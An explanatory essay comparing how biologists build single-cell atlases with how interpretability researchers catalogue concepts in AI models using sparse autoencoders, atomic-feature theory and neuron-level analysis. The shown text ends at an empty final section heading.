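# What cell-type atlases teach about cataloguing the concepts inside large AI models

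## How cell atlases and concept dictionaries are made

A cell atlas is a reference collection of cells that biologists have sorted into kinds and labelled so that other laboratories can compare new samples against it. The best-known, the Human Cell Atlas, is an international project that began in 2016 to map the cells of the healthy human body. Textbooks usually list a few hundred kinds of human cell, but Borthwick writes in *Biology’s most ambitious map yet* that the reality is much more complex, since cells can look alike and behave differently. Biologists use "cell type" for a group of cells that share a lasting pattern of gene activity, form or function. A "cell state" is a passing condition, such as activation or stress, that can look like a type in the data.

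Large AI models also pose a cataloguing problem. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it can predict the next word. The intermediate numbers result from training rather than design. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know which concepts these numbers stand for. Since 2023, many of them have used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which produces a list of thousands or millions of candidate concepts. A concept catalogue would be a shared, maintained list of this kind, with the evidence for each entry.

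Atlas builders have spent a decade working out how finely to divide cells into types, how to pool data from different sources, what to call the groups, and who should maintain the list. Anyone cataloguing the concepts inside an AI model faces similar questions. Few published works compare the two fields directly. How much one can teach the other depends on how similar their procedures are, which is easiest to judge by going through both.

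### From a piece of tissue to a reference atlas

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies for each gene in thousands of individual cells at once. *Establishing single cell RNA transcriptomics* (Cole, 2025) describes the procedure, starting with the laboratory work.

The laboratory first breaks the tissue into single cells, using enzymes to digest the material between them and gentle pipetting to separate them, ideally in under half an hour and with more than 80% of the cells still alive. Speed matters because the treatment itself changes which genes the cells switch on. In the most common method, the loose cells then flow through a device that encloses each one in a tiny droplet with a bead carrying short DNA tags. Every RNA copy from one cell receives the same cell barcode plus a random sequence of its own. The laboratory can then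 pool everything, sequence it in one go and still tell which cell each molecule came from. It has to copy the material many times before sequencing, so software later uses the random sequences to merge duplicates and count each molecule once. A widely used commercial system handles between 500 and 20,000 cells in a run, and its maker recommends at least 20,000 reads for each cell.

These steps produce a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. scverse's *Preprocessing and clustering*, a tutorial for a popular set of Python tools, uses a table covering 36,601 genes in 8,785 bone marrow cells from healthy donors. The analyst drops cells with fewer than 100 detected genes and genes detected in fewer than three cells. Software also flags likely "doublets", pairs of cells that shared a barcode and so look like one odd cell.

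Some cells yield more reads than others for purely technical reasons, so the counts need normalising. If $n_{cg}$ is the count of gene $g$ in cell $c$, the usual formula is

$$x_{cg} = \log\left(1 + s\,\frac{n_{cg}}{\sum_{g'} n_{cg'}}\right)$$

where $s$ is a scale factor common to all cells. Most genes barely vary from cell to cell, and the standard practice is to keep the 2,000 that vary most. Principal component analysis then replaces those 2,000 columns with a few dozen combined axes, the ones along which the cells differ most.

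In this smaller space the software links each cell to its nearest neighbours. Bioconductor's *Clustering*, a chapter in a manual for the R language, gives one common recipe. It links two cells if they share any near neighbour, and weights the link by how many neighbours they share or how closely those neighbours rank. An algorithm for finding communities in networks, usually Louvain or Leiden, then divides the network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. Each cell belongs to exactly one cluster. On about 4,100 human blood cells, the chapter's first run gives 12 clusters, or 5 after the analyst lowers a setting called resolution.

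So far the clusters have only numbers. To name them, the analyst tests which genes are more active in one cluster than in all the others and compares the top of that list with what biologists already know. A gene that helps identify a cell type is called a marker gene. For example, *CD14* and *FCN1* point to one kind of monocyte. Automatic tools can also propose names. In the scverse tutorial, a classifier called CellTypist, whose labels come from immune cells in 20 tissues, labelled a previously "Unknown" cluster "Pro-B cells". The tutorial still describes annotation, the naming and describing of clusters, as laborious and repetitive, with several rounds of splitting and relabelling.

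An atlas combines data from several experiments of this kind. Bojović, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Sketching T cell atlases in the single‐cell era*, list six steps for building one: define the scope, collect the datasets, integrate them, check the quality, annotate, and share. Integration means placing datasets from several sources in one space while removing batch effects, the differences that come from how a laboratory produced its data. One atlas they describe combines roughly 400,000 T cells, a class of immune cell, from 316 cancer patients and 35 datasets. They also advise builders to choose an integration method whose fitted model others can reuse. With such a model, a laboratory can place cells from a new sample among labelled ones and infer their likely types, instead of clustering them from scratch.

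### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Every layer includes a feed-forward block (or MLP block), whose hidden units are the model's neurons. Neurons look like natural entries for a catalogue because they already exist, and anyone can count them and record which texts trigger each one.

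Early attempts to catalogue the concepts inside AI models found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A label for such a neuron would have to list all its triggers, and knowing that the neuron was active would not show which of them had set it off.

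Most of the field came to explain these mixtures by superposition. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If every concept needed a direction wholly separate from the rest, a layer of that size could hold only 512 concepts. But the space has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and according to the superposition hypothesis, networks use them. Each concept gets its own direction, which runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The concepts interfere with one another somewhat, because a concept that is present also registers faintly along the directions of others. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, which seems to be true of text, since a given sentence involves very little of what a large model has learned.

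Some researchers no longer accept the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in Inception v1, and several groups went back to studying neurons directly in 2026. But the dictionaries researchers publish and use today grew out of the hypothesis, and their design is hard to understand without it.

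### Training a sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions across many neurons, cataloguing them requires finding those directions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, and superposition supposes that there are more. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not have this limit. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

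Researchers begin by running the model over a large body of text and recording its activation at one chosen layer for every token. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion such recordings, from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAE then has to pass each recording through two steps. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they are

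$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the recorded activation, with $d$ numbers. The encoder, in the upper line, turns it into a new list $z$ with $F$ numbers, where $F$ is usually much larger than $d$. In the simplest version the function $\sigma$ replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder, in the lower line, tries to rebuild the activation from $z$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction $d_i$ in the space of activations, so the decoder's output is a weighted sum:

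$$\hat{h} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights so as to make a loss small. In the original recipe the loss is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{F} |z_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the recorded activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the size of each non-zero entry of $z$, with $\alpha$ setting the penalty's weight. A feature is a direction $d_i$ together with the encoder's rule for when $z_i$ rises above zero. The dictionary is the list of all $F$ features, and $F$ is called its width.

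As a toy example, suppose a layer holds only two numbers and the model uses it for three concepts: Korean text along (1, 0), dialogue along (0, 1) and web requests along (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose also that the SAE has found exactly these directions, the encoder uses the same three as its rows, the biases are zero and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

A line of Korean dialogue might produce the activation (2, 1). Multiplying it by the encoder's rows gives 2, 1 and −2. The negative number becomes zero, so $z$ = (2, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A web request of strength 5 produces (−3, −4). The encoder's scores are −3, −4 and 5, so $z$ = (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction is again perfect. The first of the layer's two numbers changes for both Korean text and web requests, much like the mixed neuron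 of 2023.

The penalty matters even when reconstruction is perfect. The same web request can also be written as 3 parts Korean text, 4 parts dialogue and 10 parts web request, because (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (−6, −8) = (−3, −4). Both versions have a reconstruction loss of zero, but the penalty is 1.7 for this version and 0.5 for the one that uses web request alone.

If Korean text of strength 2 and a web request of strength 5 appear on the same page, the activation is (−1, −4) and the scores are −1, −4 and 3.8. Only the web request is kept, so the description omits the Korean text. The rebuilt activation is (−2.28, −3.04), with a squared error of 2.56. Such interference is milder in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two, but it is still why the scheme depends on concepts rarely appearing together.

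The details of the 2023 recipe have since changed. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on their 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 closely. They had to keep resetting features that had stopped activating on any text. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of $z$ for each token. In their main experiments on the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues keep 64 of 16,384 entries. Other designs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The two equations for encoding and decoding have stayed the same.

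Features have no names after training. To describe one, researchers run more text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active and have a language model write what they share, which is called an automatic explanation. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing dictionaries, hosts a set of dictionaries that Adam Karvonen released in May 2026 for Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of them has about 65,000 features for layer 32. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained its feature 8970 in one word, "clamping". The examples on that feature's page come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each. The site also hosts dictionaries for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so the method is still in use.

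The label "clamping" is a guess about what the feature tracks. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines a feature as a number that the network computes and a concept as something that a person can state in words. A feature counts as interpretable if its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. The loss rewards accurate and sparse rewriting but does not guarantee that features will be interpretable. The hope is that such rewriting will mostly line up with concepts that people can state.

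### Setting the two side by side

Both procedures start from a large table of measurements, use an algorithm to find structure in it, and name that structure only afterwards. The table below pairs their parts. The pairing is an inference from the two procedures and does not come from either literature.

| Cell atlas | Concept dictionary | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Recorded activation for one token | One row of the data |
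| Gene | Dimension of the activation | One column of the data |
| Cluster | Feature | What the algorithm returns |
| Laboratory or protocol | Random seed, layer or model | Where unwanted differences can come from |
| Marker gene | Top-activating text | Evidence for the name |

Published work draws parts of the connection. In *Visualizing the structure of RNA-seq expression data using grade of membership models*, Dey, Hsiao and Stephens (2017) applied a family of statistical models that language researchers use for documents with several topics to gene activity in tissues and single cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two AI models that learn from the gene activity of cells, and compared the resulting features with cell types, using 3,000 cells of 56 types. At one layer of scGPT, 2,028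 of 2,048 features were more active in at least one type than chance would explain. With about 2,000 features and 56 types, the relation cannot be one to one, so many features must share a type or mark something finer or broader than a type.

The two sides of the table's last row match only loosely. A marker gene is a column of the data that has a name and often decades of research on what it does, while a dimension of an activation has neither. Someone annotating cells can therefore interpret the columns directly, but someone annotating features has to go back to the rows and look at the texts. The row on unwanted differences also mixes two situations. Changing the laboratory, layer or model changes the measurements, whereas changing the random seed affects only the SAE trained on them.

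### Where the correspondence breaks

The pairing of clusters with features is the weakest of the five. Clustering puts each cell in one group, whereas an SAE describes each activation as a sum of several features (64 in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues). *Human embryoid bodies as a novel system for genomic studies* says that clustering assumes each cell has "a single true identity". That assumption fits poorly when cells are developing from one type into another, or when cells of different types are performing the same task.

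Biologists have a tool that drops the assumption. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, describe cells through gene programmes, sets of genes that a cell switches on together. Identity programmes belong to one cell type, as in a liver cell. Activity programmes, such as the one for cell division, can run in many types. The data show only the mixture, and matrix factorisation tries to recover the ingredients. It approximates the table of cells and genes, $X$, by a product of two smaller tables:

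$$X \approx U G, \qquad \text{so that for one cell} \qquad x_c \approx \sum_k u_{ck}\, g_k$$

Each row $g_k$ of $G$ is a programme, with a weight for every gene, and $u_{ck}$ is how much cell $c$ uses programme $k$. Apart from the bias, this equation has the same form as the decoder equation of an SAE. Clustering is the special case in which each cell has a usage of 1 for one programme and 0 for the rest. A feature therefore corresponds more closely to a gene programme than to a cluster or a cell type.

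Kotliar and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with clustering on simulated data from 15,000 cells of 13 types, with one activity programme running in some cells of four types. Allowing 5% false discoveries, their version of matrix factorisation recovered 61% of the genes in the activity programme. This was modestly better than the 56% recovered by a clustering with access to the true labels, which is more accurate than any real clustering could be. Clustering also wrongly assigned genes of the activity programme to the identities of the four cell types that ran it. In a real dataset of 52,600 cells from brain organoids (small lumps of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory), they found 28 identity programmes and only three activity programmes. Most cells used one programme heavily and the others little, so giving each cell one label loses rather little information in tissue like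 this.

T cells are harder to catalogue because a cell's type and its current activity have overlapping effects on its RNA. In *Reproducible single-cell annotation of programs underlying T cell subsets*, Kotliar, Curtis and colleagues (2025) catalogued 46 programmes from 1.7 million T cells in seven datasets. They named many of the programmes after their most heavily weighted genes, such as *FOXP3* for regulatory T cells. They also re-examined a published clustering of T cells from COVID-19 patients. One cluster, made up of cells responding to interferon (a signal the body releases during infection), contained both experienced memory cells and many cells that had never met their target, apparently because the shared response affected the clustering more than the difference in type did. In a separate test on ten standard T-cell subsets, a classifier using the programmes reached a balanced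 accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for clustering.

Biologists still use clusters. *A Gene-Program Architecture of Mouse T cells* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added 200 gene programmes alongside the existing labels in an atlas of about 800,000 mouse T cells, so each cell has both a place on the map and a profile of programmes. Concept dictionaries mostly use profiles without clusters. This is probably right for language, because a token can fit several categories at once, such as one in a line of Korean dialogue about tax law.

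Even gene programmes match features only in part, because biologists reduce the number of dimensions, while a dictionary lists more features than there are dimensions. The biologists' procedures turn 36,601 genes into a few dozen axes, and those into a dozen clusters or a few dozen programmes. The SAEs in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* list 4,608 features for a space of 1,152 dimensions, and the features' directions spread almost evenly through it. With more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written exactly in many ways, like the two versions of the web request above, and only the sparsity requirement determines which one is used. Matrix factorisation can also have multiple solutions, which Kotliar and colleagues dealt with in 2019 by averaging over many runs, but it isn't designed to have surplus directions. The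 form of it they settled on also allows no negative numbers, so one programme cannot cancel another as the web request cancelled the Korean text.

The other difference is that a cluster in a cell atlas is made up of physical cells, which sat in the tissue beside particular neighbours before anyone sequenced them. An algorithm produces the clusters, just as one produces the features in a concept dictionary, but biologists can check a cluster without relying on that algorithm. Cole describes picking marker genes for a doubtful cluster, staining an intact piece of the animal for their RNA and looking at where the stain appears. Biologists combined this kind of staining with sequencing to find how glial cells, the supporting cells of nervous tissue, are distributed in the brains of squid and their relatives.

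Researchers have features to catalogue only after they train a dictionary, and a second SAE trained from a different random start will learn a somewhat different list. Before that, they have only the model's weights, neurons and activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists in that they can repeat their measurements. Standard sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same one twice, but a model with fixed weights gives essentially the same activations each time it runs on the same text. Researchers who doubt a feature can also test it on any sentence they write.

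## The view that there is a fixed stock of concepts to find

On one view, a model is composed of features, a fixed stock of concepts that each have their own direction. These concepts exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary on the model, and dictionaries differ because each one recovers only some of them. If this view is right, a catalogue entry can be true or false of the model, and researchers could in principle finish the catalogue.

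Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned this view into a mathematical theory that makes predictions. They call each concept in the stock an atomic feature, or atom.

### From one postulate to a unique dictionary

The theory starts from a single postulate. For every text $x$, the model's representation $f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers, is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

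The columns $a_1, \dots, a_M$ of $A$ are the directions of the atoms, and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly atom $i$ is present in the text. The equation has the same form as the decoder of an SAE, but the postulate is a claim about the model itself rather than something researchers fit. $M$, the number of atoms, can be much larger than $d$, but no text uses more than $K$ atoms, and no strength is negative.

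The directions also have to be distinct enough that two short descriptions never coincide. For some constant $\gamma$ above zero, every combination $v$ of at most $2K$ atoms must satisfy

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

If two different descriptions with $K$ atoms each produced the same representation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that sums to zero, which the condition forbids. So the representation determines which atoms a text contains. The toy layer from earlier, with three concepts in two dimensions, meets the condition only if each text contains a single concept.

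Theorem 1 adds an assumption about the texts: every set of $K$ atoms must occur together somewhere, in sufficiently varied proportions. Then no well-behaved dictionary can describe all the texts exactly with fewer than $K$ entries per text. If a well-behaved dictionary describes them exactly with $K$ entries per text and has the same width as the atomic dictionary, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must use at least $2K$ of them for some text. The theorem does not exclude longer dictionaries, so the atomic dictionary is unique only among efficient ones. Peng and colleagues supply machine-checked proofs, so any dispute should be about the assumptions.

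They give an example of why invented concepts tend to be less efficient. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk from your window every day and want the smallest vocabulary for describing your life. The word "sidewalktree" covers the usual view, but to describe a tree standing alone you would also need "nosidewalk" to remove the sidewalk. A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalk" also has two words, but it describes the lone tree with one word instead of two.

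Real dictionaries are too small to hold the whole stock and reconstruct activations only approximately. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of width $m$ whose error is close to the best possible recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

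where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and more atoms pass the threshold, so larger dictionaries recover a longer and longer stretch from the top of the frequency ranking. Two dictionaries can then disagree about rare atoms even though the stock is fixed.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary's width, so quadrupling the width roughly doubles the number. SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires that the dictionary use the true number of atoms per text, $K$, which nobody knows for a real model, and that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appear without the other. Theorem 3 relaxes this last condition for hierarchies, in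 which "dog" never appears without "pet".

### Three tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, mostly so that search software can compare texts. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. The narrowest could use 32 features per text and the widest 128. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so chance matches are unlikely.

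The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider ones. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen feature that persisted was more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't 80 to 92% of the time.

Wide dictionaries support this view less clearly. Only 48.5% of the 32,768 Gemini features had matches in both larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues retrained that SAE from another random seed, 54.5% of its features reappeared, compared with 87.0% at width 4,096 and 91.8% at width 512. Much of the loss at large widths therefore seems to come from retraining rather than the change in width. This is consistent with the theory if the unstable features are rare ones, but nearly half of the features at that width still depend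 on the training run.

A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the full collection, on its Wikipedia-based datasets, on datasets without Wikipedia material, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. With principal component analysis fitted to the same collections, no directions matched for most pairs, and never more than 15% did. Some pairs share texts, which must help, but at least 26% of the directions matched even in pairs with no dataset in common.

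The third test is about broad and narrow concepts. Earlier work found that a broad feature in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If atoms exist at both levels, the broad feature should eventually return as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues used 200,000 English words sorted by their first one or two letters, 69,182 cities sorted by country and continent, and 123,495 species sorted by taxonomic group. They looked for the single feature that best picked out the members of each category. Average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of all three hierarchies.

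Some broad features did disappear and return along the way. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for "begins with a" was active on three groups of such words.

| Width | Words in *ab-* | Words in *ap-* | Words in *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain the dip. A dictionary with room for one feature on the subject will learn something like "pet". With room for two, it does best with "pet cat" and "pet dog", which leaves no feature that is active for pets in general. With room for three, it can have "pet", "cat" and "dog". However, the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use 128 features per text, the same number as the largest. A tight limit on features per text may therefore matter more than width.

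They also ran an ordinary clustering algorithm on the same data. As the number of clusters rose, the clusters got smaller, whereas the wider SAEs kept about as many broad features as the narrow SAEs and added rarer features. This is expected because an SAE can give a text several features at once. The 131,072-wide Gemini dictionary contains "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns / rösti" as separate entries, and a recipe can activate all three.

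These results are good evidence that SAEs find something more stable than their reputation suggests. They are weaker evidence for a fixed stock of concepts, because common topics might produce common features even without one. The results also depend on the choice of sparsity. With 128 features per text instead of 32, the persistent share at width 4,096 fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. Theorem 1 rests on a demanding assumption, since no real collection of texts contains every combination of concepts. An embedding model also summarises a whole text, while a catalogue of a chatbot's concepts would have to cover its activations token by token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test, which is the running list of numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer.

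They also raise the bolder possibility that different models draw on the same stock, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they compared which texts activated each feature, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the widest Gemini dictionary (roughly 8%) had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a Nemotron feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to about 27,000.

### Whether a better algorithm gives a repeatable list

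If the stock of concepts is fixed, some of the disagreement between training runs comes from the SAE, and a better algorithm should reduce it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the encoder, which computes all the coefficients in one pass. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation.

In the toy layer, the encoder missed the Korean text on the page that also contained a web request. Searching instead for the coefficients with the lowest loss finds both concepts, with strengths of 1.875 for Korean text and 4.875 for the web request. Both are slightly low because the sparsity penalty favours small numbers. ConSDL therefore refits the chosen coefficients without the penalty, which here gives the true strengths, 2 and 5. It also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly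 the same direction, because otherwise the dictionary fills up with duplicates.

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on artificial activations built from known concepts. It recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, but a common kind of SAE did not. When all concepts were equally frequent, the similarity between the SAE's dictionary and the true one fell from 0.98 with 3,072 concepts to 0.18 with 12,288. SAEs can therefore fail badly even when a fixed stock of concepts exists, so disagreement between them does not show that a real model lacks one.

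The gains were smaller on real activations. Choi and colleagues used two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and trained each dictionary from three random seeds. Averaged over the four models, the similarity between runs was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for coefficients. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of them on each measure. Results may have been better on artificial data because real activations contain more concepts, or concepts whose frequencies are more uneven. It may also be that real activations are not sparse sums of directions, in which case the postulate of Peng and colleagues would be false.

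Their results on width fit poorly with the atomic theory. In one image model, a ConSDL feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times as wide, for such things as fur, tails and puppies. Two ordinary SAEs kept almost the same retriever feature at both widths. Across all four models, ConSDL, the more repeatable method, also replaced broad features with finer ones more often. Perhaps the retriever feature would return in a still wider dictionary, like the feature for words in *a*. But the larger ConSDL dictionary already used about 128 features per activation, the setting at which the dip in Peng and colleagues' results disappeared. The two teams studied different models, so this comparison is not conclusive.

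### Cell types as real kinds

Biologists have a similar view about cells. They think something inside the cells of each type keeps them similar, so a cell type is more than a group of cells with similar measurements. The usual candidate is a small set of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Almeida, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Employing core regulatory circuits to define cell identity*, propose defining a cell's identity by this core set and the factors that interact with it.

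The best evidence comes from interventions. *Human Cell Atlas and cell-type authentication for regenerative medicine* cites a classic case in which biologists forced fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell, to produce a single transcription factor called MYOD, and the cells turned into skeletal muscle. If a cell type were only a convenient label for a list of correlated genes, we would have little reason to expect one change to cause so many others.

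Evolutionary biologists add that cells inherit these regulatory sets. They treat a type as a lineage whose gene activity can evolve independently of other types, much as a species can. *The evolutionary origin of bilaterian smooth and striated myocytes* describes how the gut muscle of insects and the heart muscle of vertebrates each changed from smooth to striated, acquiring different contractile machinery while keeping their ancestral core regulators. By this definition, a type can persist even when the appearance and function of its cells change greatly.

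More evidence comes from DNA methylation, small chemical tags on the DNA that help control which genes a cell can use. *A DNA methylation atlas of normal human cell types* covers 39 types sorted from 205 healthy tissue samples. Samples of the same type from different people were more than 99.5% identical. If the classification reflected only the habits of laboratories, it would be unlikely to match a separate chemical record so well.

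Zhou, Wu and colleagues published *Human Body Single-Cell Atlas of 3D Genome Organization and DNA Methylation* in *Science* in July 2026. They measured and compared DNA methylation and the way DNA folds inside the nucleus, which brings distant stretches into contact. They took both measurements in the same 86,689 cells from 16 human tissues and distinguished 35 major cell types and 206 subtypes.

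A cell's DNA folding and its methylation often indicated the same cell type, but not always. The Salk Institute's *Two ways to read a genome* (2026) describes skeletal muscle fibres whose DNA was folded as in mature muscle while its methylation still resembled that of muscle stem cells. The opposite combination almost never occurred, although measurement noise alone should produce both. The researchers think that these cells were still maturing and that folding changes before methylation does. They found similar mismatches in Schwann cells, which support nerves outside the brain, and in placental trophoblasts.

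Someone who believes in real types can accept this explanation, since a cell that is changing type should look mixed for a while. Serpico and Guala (2025) defend a general version of this position in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, arguing that some kinds consist of distinct paths of development, which can look like a continuum in a snapshot. But even if types are real, there may not be one correct list of them. Slater (2013) points out in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds* that biologists might legitimately classify cells by developmental history, structure, function or location, and that these may give different groups.

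MYOD is a mechanism that helps to explain why the properties of muscle cells occur together, and biologists can manipulate it. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues has no counterpart to it. In that theory, atoms are selected because they make descriptions short. This may be a sign of something real in the model, but it does not identify what in the network makes a concept's properties occur together.

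### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against a fixed stock would be two wide dictionaries for the same model that differed on common concepts, even though both reconstructed its activations equally well and almost perfectly, using equally few features. Differences on rare concepts would prove little, because the recovery principle guarantees only the common ones. Broad, common features that disappeared and did not return, however wide the dictionary became, would also count against the view. For cells, the equivalent would be mature cells whose type consistently differed depending on whether it was determined from methylation or folding, with no sign that the cells were changing.

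Defenders of this view can explain away any failure by saying that the dictionary was too narrow or used the wrong number of features per text. Peng and colleagues already reason this way about Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which features for neighbouring places in San Francisco point in similar directions. They infer that the sparsity penalty was too high. They may be right, since in their own Gemini dictionaries the directions for related word beginnings became nearly unrelated at the largest width. But for a fair test, researchers would need to fix a rule for setting sparsity before they count the matches.

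## The view that neurons are the units to catalogue

Researchers have to argue about sparsity settings only if they train a dictionary. Some now think they don't need one because the network already has its own units, the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed place in the weights before anyone studies it, much as the body consists of cells before a laboratory takes a sample. On this view, a catalogue should describe the neurons and group those that do similar work. The comparison with cells is an inference and does not come from these researchers.

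In many recent language models, a neuron computes its activation from two scores. If $x$ is the input to the feed-forward block, then for neuron $j$

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad m = \sum_j h_j\, w_j$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so the first score works as a gate. The vector $w_j$ is the neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training, and $m$ is what the whole block adds to the residual stream. With a gate score of 3 and a second score of −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron adds about $-5.7\,w_j$ to $m$. With a gate score of −3 and the same second score, the activation is only about 0.3. Positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and a catalogue may need an entry for each.

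The right-hand equation has the same form as the decoder of an SAE, but the network computes every $h_j$ itself and the sum is exact. There is therefore no reconstruction error, and two laboratories with the same weights will get the same list. In the recorded data, though, a neuron is a column, like a gene, so a list of neurons may resemble a list of genes more than a list of cells. Genes are also a fixed set, yet one gene can do different things in different tissues, so a fixed set of units does not guarantee that each has a single meaning.

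### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from early checks on Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the poles do mainly one job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Neurons looked much less interpretable in 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

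Better models and tools may explain much of this change, but the estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It may have several jobs if weak activations count, but only one if they don't. From a closer look at small samples of strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs, but it was often responding when the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text.

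Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons come to detect more, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary to anyone who sees only the finished model, so a catalogue might have to record how such a neuron developed, as evolutionary biologists do for cell types.

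Cammarata's account of model size comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behave the same way, the size of the model determines how detailed the catalogue is. A cataloguer could still group neurons into broader entries, but would have to go back to something like a dictionary to divide them more finely.

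### What a neuron adds to the model

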